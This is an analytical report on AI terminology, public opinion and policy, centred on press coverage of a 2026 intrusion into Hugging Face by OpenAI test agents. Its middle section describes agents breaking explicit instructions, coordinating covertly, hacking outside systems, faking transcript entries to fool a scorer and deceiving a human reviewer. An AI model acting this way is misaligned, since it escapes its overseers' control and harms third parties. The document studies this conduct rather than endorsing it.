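A late-2023 analysis of Google searches tested the distraction claim more directly by checking whether searches about existential risk predicted fewer searches about present harms when general interest in AI was held constant. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by about 0.1. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero. The method assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so these figures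 are weak evidence of anything except the absence of a large effect.

Grants to organizations that work on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where the critic Alex Hanna works, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced they would spend more than $200 million on such work.

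A large diversion of money in 2023 therefore looks unlikely. A smaller one remains possible, because the AI boom raised interest in almost everything connected with AI, and nobody knows what these groups would have received without the extinction debate. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so a change in their priorities might not have been visible yet. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found that warnings of extinction didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. The experiments have different weaknesses from the funding evidence, so the agreement between the two makes each somewhat more convincing.

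### What the polls show

In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues reported a lack of good tracking studies and found mixed evidence about whether opinion on AI was becoming more negative. Pollsters have since repeated several questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Gallup (2026) and Quinnipiac University (2026) ask how AI will affect the number of jobs, and *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports how many workers fear for their own jobs.

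| What Americans think | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Gallup) | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac University) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Technology could make my job obsolete, workers only (Saad) | 20% (2025) | 27% (2026) |

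Most of the rise in Pew's figure came between December 2022, when it was 38%, and August 2023, when it was 52%. It has stayed at around half since. Comparisons with 2021 are slightly unreliable because, as Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Pew then gave people a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The answer options also affect the results. In Pew's latest survey, 37% chose the middle option, equally concerned and excited, which some other polls don't offer. But Roser compared five surveys of randomly recruited Americans, each with its own wording, and in all five more people were negative about AI than positive.

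In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, 73% of Americans were also very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fear for jobs grew between 2025 and 2026 even though warnings of catastrophe were common, which suggests that such warnings do not crowd out concern about jobs.

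Voters can worry about AI without ranking it above other problems. In a poll of May and June 2026, 27% of American voters said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Before the November elections, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

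### The case that coverage sets the agenda

News coverage may determine which subjects people think about, even if no single article changes anyone's mind. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named this effect agenda-setting in 1972. They had asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues of the 1968 presidential campaign and compared the answers with how much coverage the news media gave each issue. The voters' ranking of the issues matched the media's almost perfectly.

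That was a correlation, but a later experiment showed that coverage can cause public discussion. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White reported in Science in 2017 that they had persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them randomly choose when groups of outlets would publish stories on a given policy subject. A handful of articles led Twitter users to write extra posts on that subject over the following week, equal to about 63% of a normal day's total.

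If a few small outlets can do that, the sixfold rise in AI coverage after ChatGPT should have had a considerable effect on what people discussed. Pew's measure of concern rose 14 points in roughly the same months. The experiments on AI messages would have missed most of this because their control groups had also lived through years of AI news. The experiments measure only the effect of reading about five more headlines, and those headlines will seem to have no effect if the first hundred stories had already caused most of the change.

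The argument that news coverage sets the public agenda has weak points. ChatGPT's launch let people try a chatbot as well as read about it, and someone who watched it write a passable essay could start to worry about their job without reading any news coverage. Coverage can also follow opinion, as editors run more stories on whatever readers already care about. The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka have argued that news reflects both public opinion and government policy. And if coverage sets the agenda, it's odd that so few voters rank AI among their top concerns after almost four years of heavy reporting. The best reply is that AI has to compete for attention with wars and prices, which also fill the news.

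Timing can help rule out some explanations. If concern rose before coverage did, coverage didn't start the rise. If concern rose just as much among people who avoid the news, something other than the news was probably responsible. To check this, researchers need to follow the same people over time and know what they read. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* describes a design of this kind. It combines a content analysis of news about ChatGPT with repeated surveys of the same people, begun shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Even so, people choose their own newspapers, and those who are already anxious may choose the more alarming ones.

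Agenda-setting concerns which subjects the press covers, so it could explain how concern moves from one danger to another, but not whether "rogue" frightens people more than a plainer word. Still, a word's emotional charge might help to set the agenda by getting a story read. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues published an analysis in Nature Human Behaviour of thousands of randomized trials in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines for the same story. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length increased the click rate by about 2.3%. The words differed in what they described as well as in their charge, so charge alone may not explain the clicks. But because the story stayed the same, the headline's wording clearly affected how many people went on to read it. If this also holds for AI, a headline with "rogue" could bring more people to a story about a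 security failure than a plainer headline would, without making any of them more worried.

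## The word "rogue" in coverage of the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Reporters, company staff and critics gave many competing descriptions of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, and by late August anyone could check those descriptions against detailed public reports. This makes the intrusion a good case for working out what "rogue" adds to a description of the events.

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents the test that led to the intrusion, ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them discovered one another on an improvised message board and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt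 works at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises to study the agents' messages and written reasoning.

Early accounts, including OpenAI's, explained the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents already had a way to produce correct answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

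### How "rogue" entered the headlines

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before the company knew whose agents had broken in. It refers to "the attacker" and to an "autonomous AI agent system" that drove the intrusion from start to finish. A reader that week could reasonably have pictured criminals using AI. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and that nobody had sent them. The change from "attacker" to "rogue AI" therefore partly reflected new information about who was behind the attack.

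In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote of a "security incident" and an "unprecedented cyber incident", and described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It did not use the word "rogue", but headlines the next day attributed the word to the company, including BBC News' *OpenAI says its AI went rogue and launched 'unprecedented' cyber-attack* (2026). Fatimah (2026) did the same in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, for the German broadcaster DW, but quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling it "a significant security incident". A Reuters story, published in Fiji as FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), also reported that OpenAI said an agent went rogue.

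The blog post behind these stories doesn't contain the word "rogue", though someone at OpenAI may have used it in conversation with a reporter. For any reader who takes the word to imply rebellion, the reporters attributed to OpenAI a claim it had not made.

Headlines also differed in the verbs they used with "rogue." Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* presents OpenAI's statement as a confession. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* present it as an accusation against the models. "Blamed" fits only part of what OpenAI wrote. It said that its models drove the incident, but also that it had left its usual safeguards off on purpose and needed better monitoring.

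Navaroli, in Columbia Journalism Review, criticizes journalists for borrowing the companies' anthropomorphic language. They did borrow some phrases, such as "hyperfocused," which came from OpenAI. But in July, "rogue" came mostly from journalists, who then attributed it to the company.

By August 26, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, "rogue" had become an ordinary label. Forlini (2026) mentions "the rogue AI incident" in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* without explaining or defending the phrase.

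### Five descriptions of the same event

Two other descriptions spread after the reports came out. Dwarkesh Patel wrote in an essay for his podcast that "secret AI civilizations" had risen and fallen inside OpenAI, and compared two of the leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the intrusion "a story about OpenAI's lack of responsibility" and about neglected basic engineering. The computer scientist Cal Newport had already blamed it on "sloppiness" in July.

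| Description | Who used it | What it asserts | Feeling it carries | Whom it makes responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Went rogue" | BBC News, Fatimah | The agents broke out of their limits, and perhaps rebelled | Menace | The agents first |
| "Lost control", "escaped its control" | BBC News, Forlini | OpenAI had control of the agents and then did not | Alarm | The agents and OpenAI together |
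| "AI civilizations" | Dwarkesh Podcast | The agents built lasting institutions | Awe and dread | The agents as a group |
| "Security incident" | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Someone or something breached a system | Little, since companies use it routinely | Nobody in particular |
| Failure of basic engineering | AI Now Institute, Newport | OpenAI did not isolate or supervise its test properly | Indignation | OpenAI |

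The feelings in the table are judgments from ordinary usage, because nobody has measured them for this event.

"Security incident" hides who was responsible at least as much as "rogue" does, though critics have concentrated on "rogue". It names neither the company nor the agents, and it sounds like something that happens to every firm. Alarming language can also show that the company was responsible, as when the BBC's opening sentence reports that the models went rogue "after it [OpenAI] lost control of them". OpenAI's August account was more careful, treating the intrusion as a warning of a loss of control rather than an instance of one, and saying that models were reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control".

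### The case against the word

Khlaaf objects that "rogue" suits OpenAI because it implies that the models have an autonomy or intent that, in Khlaaf's view, they don't have. The company can then "absolve themselves of any responsibility" while presenting its products as "extremely powerful and unstoppable". In *'Going rogue'*, a column in Fortune, Ahmed (2026) extends the complaint to the words "escape" and "hallucinate" when applied to AI models. Ahmed borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the researcher Kate Crawford, who uses it to describe a shell game in which designers, deployers and customers can all say that nobody yet knows who is responsible.

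The public record strongly supports this argument, and it includes details that the word "rogue" leaves out. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion shows that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

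In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, the law professor Kate Klonick (2026) develops the point about advertising. Klonick argues that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". She reads OpenAI's July statement as an apology that also serves as an advertisement, since it describes models capable enough to break out rather than a badly run test. The remedy also brought Hugging Face into OpenAI's own program for cybersecurity customers. Klonick calls this "criti-hype", the technology historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its products and so helps to market them. In her view, it leads legislators to turn to kill switches when they should require incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to third parties.

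OpenAI's records support about half of that metaphor. The door was open when the agents built their first message board, because they used credentials that OpenAI had given to all of them and needed no security flaw. To reach the internet in July, they exploited software flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about, which is closer to picking a lock while the alarm is off.

Navaroli doubts that software can go rogue at all, and cites the Associated Press, which in September warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", although its own July report described an AI system breaking free and acting on its own. Navaroli also compares the case to a young relative on holiday who worked out that the hotel's Wi-Fi password was only a last name and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had escaped containment. The comparison is a good joke about inflated language, but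 it doesn't show that talk of misconduct excuses anyone. If the child had used the password to read other guests' files, the family would have said that the child misbehaved, and the hotel would still have complained to the parents.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a Noema magazine essay with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) makes the more ambitious argument that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. The feared machine is supposed to be intelligent enough to cope with any situation, yet it carries out a command to the letter without noticing that the result is absurd. Archer and Suhendra argue that a truly general intelligence would question the command, so they take the July agents as evidence of how limited AI still is. In their view, language models extend whatever story their instructions begin and can't step back to judge whether it makes sense. They still think such systems pose risks.

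The intrusion fits this account awkwardly, because some agents questioned what they were doing. OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO". Archer and Suhendra could answer that these agents were only writing what a hesitant character in a story would write. But a system that merely writes that a plan is forbidden can do as much damage by going ahead as one that recognizes it is forbidden. Even if their argument shows that "rogue" is the wrong word for such a system, it gives no reason to fear the system less.

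### The case against denying it

In *Going rogue*, the mathematician Olle Häggström replies to a Live Science article whose headline denied that the models had gone rogue. The article quoted Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor at Loughborough University, who said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". People had built a test that measured success by whether the models reached an objective, relaxed some of the security controls, and underestimated what the models would find.

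Häggström accepts nearly all of those facts but calls the headline's framing "deeply misleading". He explains why with a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the whole world into paperclips, people included. This machine never develops an agenda of its own either. It is dangerous because it pursues the goal it was given so competently. If "didn't go rogue" is true even of the paperclip machine, the phrase gives no grounds for relief, although most readers will find it reassuring.

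Scott Alexander argues along the same lines in *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He begins with facts that favor OpenAI or make the event less surprising: a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, OpenAI had switched off some guardrails so that the models could take it, the test environment may have been faulty, and AI systems have cheated on tests for years. He even accepts that in some sense the AI only did what it was told, but answers, "that's how misalignment was always going to work!" In his view, companies that train models to succeed at tasks will end up with models that pursue success by means nobody wanted.

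OpenAI's August account fits that prediction well. During a training run that contributed to the main model, the company found a rising rate of elaborate cheating, such as searching for hidden files, which the training then rewarded. The agents also seldom gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. None of this behavior requires malice, but the findings also support Khlaaf's argument, because OpenAI did the training and set the impossible tasks.

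Häggström also worries that the critics' suspicion of hype can turn into denial. He reports that a Swedish robotics professor, Hedvig Kjellström, suggested that the whole affair might be a publicity stunt, and that others wrote to him to defend the idea. Klonick explicitly rejects it. Hugging Face's disclosure makes it very hard to believe, since the company detected the intrusion itself and went to the police before OpenAI had said anything. A stunt would also have been expensive, since OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run in late August.

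### What the agents were told and allowed to do

Much of the July argument rested on guesses about the agents' instructions. Woodward told Stokel-Walker that the agent was asked to do something and did it. Newport wrote that ExploitGym usually comes with a "suggestion" of which flaw to exploit. Alexander assumed that nobody had told the agents not to hack other companies.

Wijk and colleagues later settled most of this. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specified flaw, and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. An instruction to use only one method rules out the others even if it doesn't list them, so the agents disobeyed. This undermines Woodward's and Newport's descriptions. It also makes the paperclip machine a poor comparison, because that machine follows its orders literally. Alexander conceded more than he needed to, because "rogue" fits an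 agent that breaks an instruction better than one that takes it too literally.

It is less clear what OpenAI permitted. The company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking requests and turned off the filters that block dangerous activity, which made an attack more likely but did not authorize one. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. Some agents may also have believed that they had permission. One treated the word "GO" as authorization, though it came from another agent, not a person. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, and one researcher suggested to the investigators that this could explain why they followed such messages.

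Whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules is harder to establish. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway because they expected it to help their shared effort to cheat. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, objects that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its decision, and that a model trained on science fiction tends to write like science fiction when a prompt reminds it that it is an AI.

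That caution is justified. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyze it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they also warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. These doubts concern what the agents knew, but the agents' actions still plainly show that they broke their instructions.

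A deflationary description can mislead readers as easily as a dramatic one, and Newport's calmer vocabulary led to a mistake. He explained an "agent swarm" as a way of managing prompts, in which one program hands parts of its job to others. On September 1 he added a correction, because OpenAI had run many hundreds of separate programs at once, though it had not intended them to communicate with each other.

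### What people mean by "rogue"

Even with the facts settled, people use "rogue" in at least three senses. Woodward and Hobbhahn disagreed over whether a rogue system must have an agenda of its own. Nobody has shown that the July agents had one. Alexander mentions a stricter sense from the writer Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The agents partly fit this definition. They reached the internet, rebuilt their message board after OpenAI had wiped it, and faked some of the entries in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. But whenever they explained why they wanted to tamper with a transcript, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a person.

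Alexander uses two of these senses in one post. He dismisses attempts to describe the event as anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue". Later, following Hammond, he counts it as mere misbehavior and asks how long it will be before an AI goes rogue in the full sense. Readers who disagree with him might be rejecting either claim.

*Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* (Rao 2026), an AI-assisted essay, offers a way to avoid the word "rogue" by separating three kinds of autonomy. An agent might invent its own final goal, devise its own plans, or organize with other agents. Rao finds no evidence of invented final goals, clear evidence of planning, and some evidence of organization. Most of what Häggström and Buckley each want to say about the intrusion can be said in these terms.

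Rao also criticizes the language of civilizations, and names the mistake after James Thurber's daydreamer Walter Mitty. A real resemblance suggests a familiar story, which then supplies details that the evidence doesn't. Information did pass from earlier agents to later ones, as it does in a civilization, but that doesn't mean the agents felt loyalty or feared death. For example, the subheading "They sacrificed their own" in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) sounds like a group killing its members. Wijk and colleagues call the same conduct "self-risking experiments", in which agents volunteered, or gave in to pressure from other agents, to try something that might make them fail their own task.

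But calling the intrusion an ordinary security failure leaves out the agents' cooperation, which is the part that surprised the investigators. The agents wrote about sacrifice, and one reasoned that going ahead was altruistic because only its peers would see the result. Patel defends his wording by arguing that this behavior makes no sense without words for intention and cooperation. Rao replies to the opposite camp that an ant trail is more than a chemical spill, even though it consists of chemicals.

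### Where only the charge is in dispute

The dispute between Häggström and Buckley comes closest to what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude. They accept the same account of what happened, both think the models kept the goal they were given, and Häggström says Buckley may define "rogue" however he likes. They disagree about whether people should hear a soothing phrase or a frightening one. Buckley worries that "rogue" suggests motives the models didn't have, while Häggström worries that denying that the models went rogue calms people with a true but irrelevant fact.

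The dispute may not be only about the word, however. Häggström thinks a system pursuing an assigned goal can be just as dangerous as one with a sinister goal of its own. If Buckley thinks the first kind is much less dangerous, their quarrel over the word comes from a disagreement about fact.

A writer can reject the word and still convey alarm, as the technology writer Glyn Moody does. His Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait, but it also reports that increasingly worried researchers want to slow AI down. It describes agents that posed as the administrator of a wiki, and another that invented false identities to get malicious code past a human reviewer. Patel makes the converse point about his own vocabulary, writing that people can call the agents programs if they prefer, but those programs still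 took over a research cluster at OpenAI. For writers who know the details, then, most of the fear seems to come from the events, though this may not be true of people who saw only a headline.

### Whether "rogue" changes whom people blame

The critics' central claim is about blame, and the writers who used "rogue" are poor evidence for it. Hobbhahn still held OpenAI responsible. Forlini's article on "the rogue AI incident" lists what OpenAI had not yet disclosed. Patel, who describes the AI in the most human terms, calls AI training "kinda sloppy" and OpenAI's scorer lazy.

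OpenAI's writing also goes against the simple version of the claim. Its July statement described the models in fairly technical terms and said little about the company's mistakes. The August account is far more anthropomorphic, with agents that "walked away" from the collective or forgot their qualms, but it is also much more self-critical. OpenAI wrote there that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed. The company may have admitted fault only because outsiders had seen the records, but that would not explain why its language also became more vivid.

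All of this shows what people wrote, but the claim is about what readers concluded. Ahmed writes that if the public believes agents act autonomously, "human responsibility for what is being built dissipates", but offers no data. Neither Klonick nor Newport cites a poll on who was to blame. The experiments on anthropomorphic wording found little or no overall effect on blame, though none of them tested "rogue". Engagious's dial tests used the intrusion, but to see whether it made a script more persuasive.

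The experiment already outlined for "rogue" could fill this gap if it asked separately how responsible the company was and how responsible the agent was. Asking people to divide 100 points between the two would build the critics' conclusion into the method, because every extra point for the agent would be taken from the company.

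## What is known about policymakers

Almost all experiments on wording and messages about AI tested members of the public. Legislators and officials might respond differently, because they have staff to check claims and parties to answer to. Nobody appears to have tested whether a phrase such as "loss of control" changes an official's opinion. One experiment tested which messages about AI interest legislators, and two surveys recorded local officials' views. Governments have also renamed their AI institutes, so researchers can compare the names with the work the institutes do.

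### An experiment on state legislators

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct an AI governance research group at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 American state legislators. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the six versions of the email, which combined three kinds of content with two framings and were assigned at random. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others received factual information and a fact sheet, and a control group received only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The framing stressed either technological competition or ethical implications. Every email included an invitation to a webinar for legislators that December.

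*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff 2023) reports that engagement was 28% higher among legislative offices that received expert information than in the control group, and 34% higher among those that received a story. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or signed up for or attended a webinar. Ethical and economic framings did equally well, whatever the legislator's party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states with less experience of AI policy.

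These increases are relative to the control group's engagement rate. If, hypothetically, 10% of control offices engaged, then 12.8% would have engaged after expert information and 13.4% after a story. With about 2,400 offices receiving each kind of content, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about three points or more. The finding that stories work as well as expert information therefore means that any difference was too small for the experiment to detect.

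A click shows that somebody in the office was curious. That person may have been an aide, and may have clicked on the story about Williams to find fault with it. Schiff and Schiff call the stories "persuasive", but they didn't measure any legislator's opinion or vote. Their control email was about a think tank, not AI, so part of the increase may only mean that legislators would rather read about AI.

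The experiment can't isolate the effect of emotive meaning, because a story about a wrongful arrest and a fact sheet make different claims. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT was released, and offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, so the same emails might attract less attention now that the subject is familiar.

On other subjects, researchers have measured what legislators do. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?* estimates that emails from constituents raised New Hampshire legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by 20 percentage points on critical votes. Adam Zelizer, in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state on real bills. He picked four of his 16 briefings at random for each legislator, so he could compare their positions on bills he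 had and had not briefed them on. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* covers five trials on substance use, in which researchers sent fact sheets with or without a personal story. These trials come closer to adding feeling while keeping the facts the same, though the outcome was again attention.

### What local officials think

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, rising from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, while the share who expected them to be negative rose from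 35% to 55%.

Hatz and colleagues asked the same questions both times, so a change in wording can't explain the shift. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is the obvious candidate, though the researchers can't rule out other influences. News coverage of AI also grew enormously that year, and the surveys can't separate the effect of its vocabulary from that of the events it reported.

Democrats and Republicans expected similar things from AI but disagreed about what to do. Democrats were more favorable to nearly every proposed policy, from stronger antitrust rules to retraining. Officials' opinions on regulation therefore seem to depend a good deal on their wider views about government. If so, a more frightening word might make officials expect worse from AI without changing their votes.

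But many of these officials had little knowledge of AI that would help them correct for a misleading word. Only 30% felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflicts. The experiments on welfare and climate suggest that words have the most effect on people who have no settled idea of what the words refer to.

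Two survey answers hint that emotive wording affects support for a proposal. Of the policymakers surveyed, 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", while 52% supported audits of hiring systems for bias. Few people would want to oppose a proposal described with three words of praise, whereas "auditing" brings to mind paperwork. But the proposals also differ in scope, and an official might reasonably want safe AI and doubt that audits would achieve it.

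### From "safety" to "security" in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The two words overlap, but "security" usually means protection against people who intend harm, while "safety" also covers accidents. Whether the change went beyond the name depends on what the institute was supposed to do before and after.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) put safety and security in scope and listed four areas for early evaluations: capabilities that malicious people could misuse, societal impacts such as biased outputs and discrimination, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the same range, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely extreme of humanity losing control of AI completely.

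The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced the new name and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also introduced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Yet in the same announcement Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the name better reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on".

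Kyle's claim of continuity holds for weapons and cyberattacks but not for bias, which the government had listed among the institute's evaluation priorities in 2023. Those priorities were only intentions, however, and if the staff had done little work on bias, the new name may have described their work better than the old remit did.

The UK's AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control after "security" replaced "safety" in its name. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's research areas include alignment, control and autonomy, and under autonomy it studies whether models can copy themselves or evade control. It has also kept some of its work on society, including research on how AI might influence people's views.

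Kyle also wrote in his letter that he had made the change because it matched "public expectations" of such a body and because his department was already dealing with bias through other programs. AI Now (2025) objected to the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning toward military and national security uses of advanced AI. It argued that weaknesses in these systems themselves threaten national security. This objection would apply even if the institute had kept its old name.

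### The American institute's three names

In May 2024, under President Biden, the Commerce Department based its new AI Safety Institute on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) lists risks to national security, public safety and individual rights as part of the institute's scope.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In his *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The center would still test AI models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It would also compare American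 systems with those of adversaries and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Individual rights do not appear among its tasks. "Demonstrable" might also exclude a loss of control that has not yet happened, though the statement gave its risks only as examples.

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a description of the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) instead saw the emphasis move from safety to "secure innovation", and found it somewhat contradictory that Lutnick would hold companies to national security standards while promising that standards would not limit them. Both readings have some support, since the testing continued but the list of tasks changed.

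The larger change came a year later, without a change of name. In a June 2026 letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd cited reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had publicly documented security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked the officials to allow such research to continue. A presidential order that month had also assigned three other parts of the government to secretly measure AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

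By October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This raised concerns because the center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The name change can't have caused the halt in publishing, because the center was reportedly ordered to stop months earlier.

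### "Super intelligence" as an official term

The center's third name came from a wider change of vocabulary. In September 2026 Trump signed an order that rebranded artificial intelligence as "Super Intelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts call the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate. In Stevenson's terms this is close to a persuasive definition, because the term keeps its grand associations while its meaning widens to include ordinary AI. The change could also cause legal confusion, since a treaty on superintelligence in the older sense might now seem to cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

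The term "super intelligence" doesn't have the same emotive meaning for everyone. *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an opinion article by Jason Blazakis in Talking Points Memo, contrasts technology optimists, who associate the term with abundance, with people who associate it with human extinction. Trump called it the "more accurate term" and said that people who refused to use it would be "THE ENEMY!"

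That threat could turn the word into a sign of party loyalty, as "global warming" once was. American AI policy seemed bipartisan at first, according to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff. If Democrats now avoid "super intelligence" because Trump favors it, a survey that uses the term will partly measure what people think of him.

### The UN panel's definition of AI

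Critics of official language often argue that it steers policy. Salvaggio (2026) makes the most detailed case in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, which criticizes a preliminary report that a United Nations panel of 40 experts published in July 2026. Salvaggio compares the report's definition of AI with earlier ones, including two from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

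| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | Calls the system "designed" |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | People define them | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit", with no source given | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit", with no source given | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | No |

The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio calls this a "system from nowhere", a machine that seems to have no makers. The panel's report describes chatbots that "have developed sycophancy", for example. Salvaggio answers that companies strengthened the flattery by training models on human ratings, and that executives then released the models. Salvaggio's version shows what a government might regulate, such as the training or the decision to release, while the report's version suggests only that something went wrong inside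 the machine.

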